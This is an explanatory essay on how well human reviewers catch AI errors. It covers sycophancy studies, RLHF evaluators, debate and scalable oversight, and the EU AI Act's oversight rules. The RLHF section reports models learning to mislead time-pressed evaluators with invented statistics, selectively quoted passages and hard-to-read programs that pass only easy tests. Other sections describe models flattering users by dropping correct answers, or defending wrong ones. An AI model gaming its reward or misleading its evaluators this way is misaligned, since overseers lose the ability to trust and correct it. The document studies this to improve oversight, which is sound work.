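The third group was the most accurate. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one consultant in this group who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel. In their Fortune article (2026), the researchers credit the group's accuracy to keeping control of the analysis and using their own judgment to evaluate the AI's output.

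That explanation is plausible, but the consultants chose how to work, and those who did their own analysis may already have been better at analysis. The group also had only about 34 people. Some may never have asked GPT-4 which brand to choose, in which case they avoided its error rather than catching it.

### An old model and a disputed answer

Downes (2026), a Canadian commentator on online learning, objects that the study used OpenAI's 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the business case may not have a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend an answer against a professor who disagreed.

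The first point limits what the study can show about current systems. Later models are much more capable, and developers have changed how they train models to respond to users. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect new models to handle tasks that defeated older ones. A model that chose the right brand would leave these consultants no error to catch. It would still make errors on harder problems, but the 2023 logs can't show how it would defend them.

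The second objection is weaker. Guessing among three brands would produce the expected answer about a third of the time, but 84.5 percent of the consultants without AI reached it. So the file probably points to one brand, at least for people with this training. But BCG professionals designed the case and BCG consultants solved it, so their agreement might partly reflect the firm's way of thinking. If the recommended brand was debatable, some of GPT-4's replies were reasonable arguments and some of the consultants' answers were wrongly counted as errors.

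### Models that give way

Most research on challenging language models has instead found that they abandon correct answers. *Sycophancy* is the usual name for this tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites Philippe Laban and colleagues, who found that models reversed their answers about 46 percent of the time when asked "are you sure?", and that accuracy fell by an average of 17 percent.

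A challenge can also lead a model to correct a mistake, so counting only the correct answers it drops is misleading. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, counted both. He gave small open models multiple-choice questions, recorded their answers, and then replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" He sent this message whether the answer was right or wrong. When the models had room for a full reply, the results were:

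| Model and test | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 70.5% | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

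MMLU and ARC are standard sets of exam-style questions. The changes for OLMo-2 could easily be due to chance, but the Qwen models clearly gained from the challenge. They gained nothing when Lee cut off their replies after 96 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), mainly because they then corrected far fewer mistakes. Tests that allow only short replies may therefore make challenges look more harmful than they are.

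Lee's rule for when a challenge helps has the same form as the arithmetic of review, with the model reviewing its own work. If a share *a* of its answers are right, and it corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and drops a share *k* of its right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

Across 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-4B corrected 147 wrong answers and abandoned 90 right ones when challenged. A model that was right 95 percent of the time and reacted to challenges at the same rates would correct only about 22 answers and abandon 129. If a reviewer saw that model switch between a right and a wrong answer, the switch would usually be a mistake. Better models may well abandon fewer correct answers, and Lee warns that larger ones may behave differently. But the models he tested still abandoned some correct answers they had been confident in. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3 percent of the correct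 answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90 percent.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result, in which challenges that offered no reason made models drop correct answers without getting them to fix wrong ones. The difference may come from the type of question. A model can sometimes find its mistake in an exam problem by working through it again, but more reasoning will not give it a fact it never learned.

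*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that models usually change their answers more when the user names an alternative than when the user only expresses doubt, and that repeated pushback overturns more answers. A reviewer who writes "I think it should be the children's brand" may therefore just get their own opinion back. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors' diagnoses influenced the AI's analysis of their cases in much the same way.

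### What a reply is worth as evidence

GPT-4 seems to have defended a wrong recommendation under repeated pressure, while other models gave up correct answers as soon as someone expressed doubt. These findings are compatible. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues in which models were overconfident in their first answers but also overreacted to contradiction, so the same model could keep its answer in one exchange and abandon it in the next.

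A reply can also sound like a concession without changing the answer. OLMo-2 opened 80 percent of its full replies on MMLU with a phrase such as "You're right", yet it dropped only about 20 percent of its correct answers. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) similarly found that affirming phrases obscure models' disagreement with users' false claims. Reviewers should compare the model's conclusions before and after the challenge instead of relying on the concession.

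Even an unchanged conclusion is evidence only if the model stands firm more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The odds that the answer is right change as follows:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers kept ÷ share of wrong answers kept)

When challenged on MMLU, Qwen3-4B kept 86.4 percent of its right answers and at most 56.8 percent of its wrong ones, so it was at least 1.5 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. If it keeps an answer, the chance that the answer is right rises from 66 percent to about 75 percent or a little more. This helps a reviewer, but up to a quarter of the answers accepted on this basis would still be wrong. If a model defends every answer, as GPT-4 reportedly did in all 132 attempts, its defence is no evidence that an answer is right.

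A reviewer rarely knows the ratio for a particular system and type of question. Evidence from outside the conversation avoids this problem, because an interview note or a spreadsheet stays the same however the reviewer phrases the question. Walsh reports that Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat. Questions to the model can still help if they lead to something the reviewer can look up. "Which interview supports this?" is more useful than "Are you sure?" if the reviewer then opens the interview. The consultants could check answers this way because they had the file and the training to understand it, unlike lay evaluators who question a model about a subject they don't know.

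The researchers also suggest using other language models to criticise the first one's output, but a critic that reads the first model's argument may repeat its mistake. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested how models respond to wrong suggestions presented in three ways. Performance fell by 34 percent on average when the suggestion came with a justification written by another model, compared with 11 and 7 percent for the other two. It would be safer to give the second model only the original file and the question, and then compare the two answers.

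## Evaluators who judge AI answers they cannot check themselves

Unlike the consultants who questioned GPT-4, the people whose ratings shape a language model often cannot check its answers. Their mistakes also affect more than one answer, because approving a wrong answer during training makes the model more likely to produce others like it.

Developers use such ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three steps:

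1. People rate a model's answers, or pick the better of two.
2. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings.
3. They adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings.

Developers need the reward model because the third step takes far more ratings than people could supply. It also reproduces the raters' systematic errors. Suppose evaluators approve 30 percent of wrong answers when the argument is clumsy and 60 percent when it is polished. On questions too hard for the model being trained, polishing its arguments would double its reward even though its answers stayed wrong.

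In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell noted that evaluators have biases and often lack specialist knowledge, and they expected advanced systems to give plausible answers with errors that are hard to notice. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because a system trained only on people's ratings might have no standard of truth other than their approval. Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to test experimentally how well people can judge such answers.

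Much of this work is now called scalable oversight, which means methods that help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One method gives the evaluator arguments for both possible answers, and another breaks a hard question into easier ones. Researchers usually test these methods on questions whose answers they know but the evaluators don't, so they can count the evaluators' mistakes.

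### Three minutes for a long story

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. One small model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs to solve puzzles.

Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the story answers. They had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading a typical story would take about 15 minutes, so they could only search it. Ten engineering and computer science students who knew the programming language judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions, and nobody told them whether an answer came from a model before or after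 RLHF.

The researchers trained the story model twice, once using a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and once using one trained on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming, instead of using a reward model, they gave a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | All evaluations that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
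|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, the models hardly got better at either task, but evaluators approved their answers more often. In the first row, the catch rate fell from 59 to 35 percent, and the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They used the full three minutes on stories both before and after RLHF, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it, so they had not become careless.

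Wen and colleagues also examined how RLHF changed the answers. Before RLHF, the story model's arguments sometimes supported one answer and then switched to the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and they cited invented statistics or genuine passages selected to support its answer. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests. Wrong programs often passed all the tests the students wrote, because these were mostly easy and the training had rewarded passing easy tests.

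### What the model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this result but ended up disputing it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the training software cut off each story after fewer than 500 tokens, although a typical story has about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that the shortened story did not contain enough information to settle the question in 86 to 88 percent of cases. The reward model received none of the story, so its scores could reflect how convincing an argument sounded but not whether the answer was correct.

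When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. When they then gave both models the whole story, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

At the same time, they switched to a newer model that could take in longer texts, and had it reason before answering instead of afterwards. To separate the effects, they ran the new model and prompts with the old shortened stories. Accuracy barely rose above chance, so most of the improvement came from letting the models see the full story. But even with the shortened stories, predicted approval no longer rose as accuracy fell, so that original pattern may depend on the particular model or prompt.

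Chandna and colleagues repeated only the training that used general chatbot preferences and did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often evaluators would approve the repaired model's wrong answers. Those answers could be just as convincing as the old ones and still do less damage, because there would be fewer of them. If 51 percent of answers are wrong and evaluators approve 46.7 percent of those, 24 percent of all answers are wrong but approved. If only 28 percent are wrong, that share is 20 percent even if evaluators approve 70.2 percent of the wrong answers.

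Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the reward model's information by design, since real evaluators can't read everything either. That is true of many evaluators, but the ones in their experiment had the story, while the reward model did not. The experiment measured how people respond to a model that learned to persuade a judge who could not see the evidence. That model fooled people who could see the evidence, at least when they had only three minutes. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models.

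The programming result is harder to interpret. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, a smaller flaw, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the training. They accept that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on their users' feedback. They doubt that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when paid evaluators give the ratings.

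### A model that people knew was usually right

Evaluators often know a system's reputation before they judge its answers, so Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that the model was right most of the time, but not always. In their first study, 192 members of the public each answered four two-choice questions: one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers had tested GPT-3.5 on the questions beforehand and chose them so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four.

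Participants scored 55 percent at first, a little better than guessing, and 71 percent after talking to the model. The model alone scored 75 percent. When its answer was right, participants typically multiplied the odds they gave to that answer by about 4.5. When it was wrong, they multiplied the odds by only about 2.2, so they had some ability to tell good answers from bad, but they still moved towards the wrong ones.

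The published figures also give a rough catch rate. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had previously got wrong, and 72 of them (37.5 percent) answered it correctly. But the researchers read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them GPT-3.5 had given the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 were lucky guesses, slips or special cases, such as a participant who already knew the answer. In the remaining 40 cases, 21 percent of the 192, people caught the error by drawing out contradictions or piecing together what the model told them.

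Participants gave wrong answers to about 18 percent of the questions that the model had got right. The model had got three times as many questions right as wrong, so the participants added about 100 mistakes and removed only 72.

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They moved less towards the model's answer than the other participants did, and they were right more often when the model was wrong. Overall they scored 73 percent and the others 69 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison for cases where the model was wrong, so it needs repeating. It is still the most useful result in the study, because evaluators want a method that helps when the model is wrong, even if it helps only then, as long as it has few drawbacks the rest of the time.

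### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The obvious objection to the first study is that people could consult only the model and spent about seven minutes on each question. For the second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers who had done well on a trial task and gave each 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75 percent of the time, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online without AI. Half the participants also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to look into when checking its answer.

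The freelancers with the list scored 73 percent and those without it 74 percent. Their answers were slightly less accurate than the ones GPT-4 had supplied, after about 1,700 hours of research if everyone used the full 20 minutes. Subject experts who looked at the lists thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions were likely to help a lay person.

Online research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who weighs evidence well will sometimes find support for a wrong answer, but on average research should make them less sure of it. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They think participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it. The effect persisted in the second part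 of the study, in which the researchers paid an extra $15 for every correct answer.

Ten other people answered the same questions without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. Two got nearly 90 percent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others did worse than almost all of those freelancers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the idea that GPT-4's answers pulled both strong and weak researchers towards its own accuracy of 75 percent. An organisation that picks its best researchers as evaluators might lose part of their advantage by showing them the AI's answer first.

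Hiding a model's answer from evaluators may not be enough because, as Recchia and colleagues point out, evaluators can often guess what the model will say. For example, staff who must decide whether a capable model is truthful about its own aims know that it will claim to be, and they may be used to it being right about everything else.

### False trust

A language model can supply an explanation with every answer, and the question is whether this helps someone who couldn't have worked out the answer alone. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, and the researchers had made sure that four of them were wrong. They measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

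false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

There were five groups of 25 people, who saw different things alongside the answer:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |
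| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |

By Palod and colleagues' own formula, bare answers produced the most false trust, although the paper says that one-sided arguments and the model's reasoning increased false trust compared with a bare answer. People who read a one-sided argument accepted slightly more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but they accepted many more right ones, so a smaller share of the answers they accepted was wrong.

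Participants shown the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers least often, and they were the only group that clearly improved on those shown the bare answer. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a gap of seven points, or even the 11 points between one-sided and two-sided explanations, could be due to chance. Participants shown the two-sided explanation were also no better at telling right answers from wrong than those shown the full reasoning. Both groups accepted right answers about 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and both had an overall accuracy of 60.4 percent. The counterarguments seem to have made people more reluctant to accept any answer without making them better at detecting errors. That reluctance is still useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

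False trust also depends heavily on how good the AI is. With the symbols from the arithmetic of review, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the wrongful override rate, it equals

*e*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *w*)]

If the AI were wrong 5 percent of the time instead of half the time, and people behaved as they did in the experiment, false trust would be 3.5 percent with a two-sided explanation and 4.5 percent with a bare answer. A company that reports low false trust may therefore have careful users or just an accurate model.

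Participants' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to its value. They called the one-sided argument helpful 83 percent of the time, more often than any other kind of explanation. When they found the model's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of its answers, but their judgments were right only 56 percent of the time. Developers who choose a style of explanation by asking users which one they like could easily pick the wrong one.

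### Two AIs arguing before a judge

In a two-sided explanation, one model writes both arguments and the evaluator weighs them alone. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, reply to each other, and try to persuade a human judge. Irving and Askell hoped that honest debaters would have the advantage, because it should be easier to expose a lie than to defend one. They tried this with human players in a game about a photograph that the judge could not see. For example, one player said truthfully that it showed a dog, and the other said that it showed a cat. Each could reveal a single pixel at the end. In casual play, the honest player usually won by narrowing the argument to a spot small enough for one pixel to settle it.

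A casual trial with a question from theoretical computer science went worse. The lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest expert didn't realise this, and the judge sided with the liar. Irving and Askell expected debate to help good judges do better than they could alone, but to make badly biased judges do worse.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on judges with strong opinions. The judges were 68 members of the public, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, who had to decide whether factual claims about the disease were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one answer. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent after a debate, but fell from 61.4 to 60.0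 percent after a session with the single adviser.

Judges with mainstream views benefited most from debate. Their accuracy fell to about 56 percent with the single adviser and rose to 71 percent with debate. The sceptics improved with both, and their gain was about five points larger with debate, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The single adviser was a weak rival, however, because the researchers had it argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Their detailed results show what this did:

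| Judge's first answer | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |

The second row shows over-reliance. Half of the judges who had been right gave up their answer when the adviser argued against it. The third row shows appropriate reliance, which was more common, but the study's design gave the judges fewer chances to benefit from it.

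Taken together, judges were right 83.9 percent of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37.4 percent of the time when it did not. If the adviser is right in a share *a* of cases and judges respond in the same way, their accuracy in percent is

83.9*a* + 37.4(1 − *a*)

This equals debate's 70.1 percent when *a* is about 0.70. Judges would have done better with a single adviser that was right more often than that, and people would probably trust a reliable adviser more than these judges trusted theirs. So the experiment shows that debate protects people from an adviser that is as likely to mislead as to help, but not that debate is better than asking a good model for its answer. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with any such method than with a modern model that argued for the answer it thought right.

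Newer work has the same limits. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after debates on questions chosen so that they would not already know the answers. A smaller gain on related topics, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant. AI judges weaker than the debaters did not improve, which matters because developers would like to replace slow and expensive human judges with models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many judges in earlier experiments went wrong because a single adviser withheld the relevant evidence. Perhaps the best argument for debate is that an opponent has a reason to bring up that evidence.

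It is also unclear whether debate will keep working as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research from 2025 that compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate did best for a given gap in ability, but the overseer succeeded less often in all four as the system grew stronger.

### When a person adds something to a stronger system

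In several of these experiments, people would have done better to accept the model's answer every time. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines how general this is by combining 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as in most human oversight.

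The combination did better than people alone, by 0.64 on a scale almost identical to *d*. But it did worse than the better of the two, by 0.23. That baseline is a demanding one, since the researchers picked the winner after seeing the results, and luck flatters whichever side comes out ahead. The average also hides a sharp split:

- When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46.
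- When the AI was better than people alone, the combination fell short of the AI, by 0.54.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the split clearly because it used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone, the AI scored 73 percent, and people with the AI's help scored 69 percent. On pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent alone, the AI again scored 73 percent, and together they scored 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. This fits the results for lay people in Recchia's first study, who knew very little about the subjects and accepted too many wrong answers and rejected too many right ones.

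A person can be useful without being better than the AI overall, as long as they know some things the AI doesn't and know which things those are. Suppose someone is certain, and right, about 20 questions in 100 and accepts the AI's answer on the other 80. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time on every kind of question, the two together get 20 + 60 = 80 right, five more than the AI alone. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, they get 96 right, only one more than the AI alone.

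Recchia and colleagues think this explains much of a more hopeful result from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a model did better than either the people or the model did alone. On factual questions, participants who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest, which takes no skill at judging its arguments. That advantage will shrink as models become able to answer the questions that evaluators can answer themselves.

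These experiments barely test whether expertise, the natural remedy, helps. The evaluators in the studies of false trust and debate, and in Recchia's first study, were lay people, and the 106 freelancers were capable researchers with no particular training in surgery or law. Wen's programming students came closest to being experts. The specialists in Recchia's second study did not act as evaluators, but helped with the questions, checked the answer key and rated the research suggestions. The 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined did include doctors, as well as students and people hired online, and the type of participant made no significant difference to how the human-AI combination compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. That result is not enough to conclude that experts add nothing. The split between the two kinds of task suggests that what matters is whether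 the person is better than the AI at the task, which a job title indicates only roughly.

Most of those experiments used older, simpler AI systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to repeat the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35, although only 171 of the results included AI alone. The researchers checked a sample of just 30 at each stage, so the agents may have misread some papers.

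The new analysis also found that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task than when both worked on all of it. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that divided the work this way. This is a correlation between studies that differ in many other ways, so the division of labour may not have caused the better results. For evaluators, dividing the work would mean judging only the parts of an answer that they can check, such as whether a quotation is genuine, as the law students in Los Angeles could. Checking quotations would still miss some errors, because Wen's story model learned to support wrong answers with real ones.

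## Laws that rely on a human reviewer

In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people improved on an AI system mainly when they were better than it at the task. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of every AI system it classes as high-risk, whether or not the reviewer is better than the system. The Act puts most duties on the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and fewer on the deployer, such as a court or hospital that uses it.

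### What Article 14 requires

The current wording is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. A provider must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

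- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Giving reviewers the power to override is easy. The bail judges, the doctors in Pakistan and the consultants all had that power, but having it did not help them recognize when to use it.

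The deployer chooses the reviewers, who must have "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to help make decisions about them. The Act sets no minimum time per case, but reviewers as rushed as the court staff in Los Angeles could argue that they lack the necessary support.

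A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face from camera footage. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer independently catches 60 percent of false matches, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent, so the pair catches 84 percent. But some pairs of faces fool nearly everybody. Suppose that half of the false matches are obvious, and that each reviewer catches all of those but only 20 percent of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 60 percent overall, but the pair catches only 68 percent.

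EU or national lawmakers can waive the second confirmation in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the rule disproportionate. A false match in those fields can deprive people of their liberty, so the exception may remove the protection where they need it most.

### Courts and the new timetable

The Act classes AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. *Recital 61*, part of the Act's preamble, justifies this by the possible effects on the rule of law and the right to a fair trial. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives examples, and its *Law Enforcement* page adds risk scores in criminal courts:

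| What the system does | High-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or its reasoning | Yes |
| Drafts decisions on small claims | Yes |
| Analyses a case and suggests which precedents apply | Yes |
| Estimates whether an offender will reoffend | Yes |
| Searches case law by keyword | No |
| Transcribes hearings | No |
| Assigns cases to judges by workload | No |
| Improves the style of a judge's draft | No |
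| Checks a judge's draft for factual questions it leaves open | No, if it doesn't suggest answers |

The last kind of tool fits the advice from the anchoring experiments, because the judge reaches a decision before seeing any AI output. Providers also have a reason to build such tools, since doing so lets them avoid the high-risk duties.

Some systems that influence judges may fall outside the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the scoring system of SCHUFA, a German credit agency, meets the Act's definition of AI. A formula that assigns fixed points, like the one in Dane County, might not meet it either. They also criticise an exemption for systems in sensitive fields that pose no significant risk, because providers decide whether their own systems qualify. A provider may sincerely believe that its system only supports a human decision but underestimate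 how much people will defer to it.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 amendment, postponed those for courts and other listed fields from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. In its proposal, the Commission attributed the delay to missing standards and guidance, among other problems.

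*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, from the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a grace period for systems already on the market, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities. A court that buys a system before December 2027 might therefore use it for more than two years before Article 14 covers it.

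### Whether a warning is enough

Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will try to satisfy the automation bias clause with a line in the manual telling reviewers not to trust the system too much. The clause covers only awareness of automation bias, which is weak protection given that doctors in Pakistan still accepted planted errors after 20 hours of AI training.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning alone should not count as compliance. Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively, and a provider that never finds out whether its warning works cannot show that its system meets this requirement. This reading is sensible, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

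Even if a warning changes reviewers' behaviour, it might not improve their decisions, because more suspicious reviewers also reject more correct answers. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, so a provider has more reason to worry about reviewers who accept too much than about those who reject too much. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this focus may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as machines do not take over the decisions.

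Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act do not explicitly require anyone to measure how often human reviewers catch the system's errors or wrongly override its correct outputs. The provider must, however, document the system's expected accuracy, including for particular groups of people. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, companies asked to document human oversight often point to an organisational chart.

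Proving that automation bias occurred would also be difficult. One wrong decision is not enough to prove it, just as one sentence is not enough to prove that a judge was anchored. Laux and Ruschemeier expect legal cases to depend on expert witnesses, who might examine what the deployer told its reviewers and whether the time stamps suggest the reviewers rushed. The logs would help, but a deployer may delete them after six months, and an error can take longer to discover.

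They add that a court decision has no correct answer outside the legal process to compare it with. This is true of the length of a criminal sentence, but some things a reviewer checks do have a correct answer, such as whether a quotation appears in the source or whether a debt buyer sued in time. A court could plant such errors in practice files and count how many its staff catch. If they caught 60 out of 100, the true rate would probably lie between 50 and 70 percent, which is precise enough to tell a useful check from a useless one. The staff would know that it was practice, so the result might overstate how many errors they catch in real cases.

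Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would demand anything so expensive. *Article 74.8*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, bars the authorities that supervise these systems from interfering with judges acting in their judicial capacity, so courts would probably have to run the tests themselves.

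The EU's older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may be harder to satisfy with a token reviewer. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if it determines whether the customer gets a loan, even though a person at the lender formally decides. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision could count as automated under the GDPR even when everyone had met their oversight duties under the AI Act.

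That test is hard to apply because a reviewer's rate of agreement with the AI, though easy to count, doesn't show how decisive the score was. The Dane County judge usually agreed with the score even without seeing it. To find out, a court would have to withhold the score in some cases, as Dane County did.

### Standards and guidance in 2026

Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that harmonised standards translate legal requirements into specifications that providers can follow to show compliance. These standards are behind schedule, and CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies responsible for them, announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

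The first standard, on quality management, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained official status under the EU AI Act on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

The standard on human oversight, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is still a draft. Public comments closed on 7 October, according to the listing from DIN, Germany's standards body. DIN describes the standard as requirements and guidance for any sector, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A standard that broad can hardly set a single rate at which reviewers in courts, hospitals and border posts must catch errors, but it could require providers to measure that rate and report it to deployers.

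A standard mainly for providers would also miss many causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the deployer controls the reviewers' workload, training and working conditions. They want the standards to require providers, and ideally deployers, to keep up with research on how people work with AI. That would be more useful than a fixed list of remedies, because the research is unsettled. For example, a test by Everett and colleagues cast doubt on the seemingly safe recommendation that doctors write down a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

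Official guidance has not settled how well a reviewer must perform either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk. The Commission notes that these guidelines are not binding and that it will publish others on the high-risk requirements. *Draft high-risk guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version of the classification guidelines.

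### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that oversight rules can do harm by making faulty systems acceptable. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

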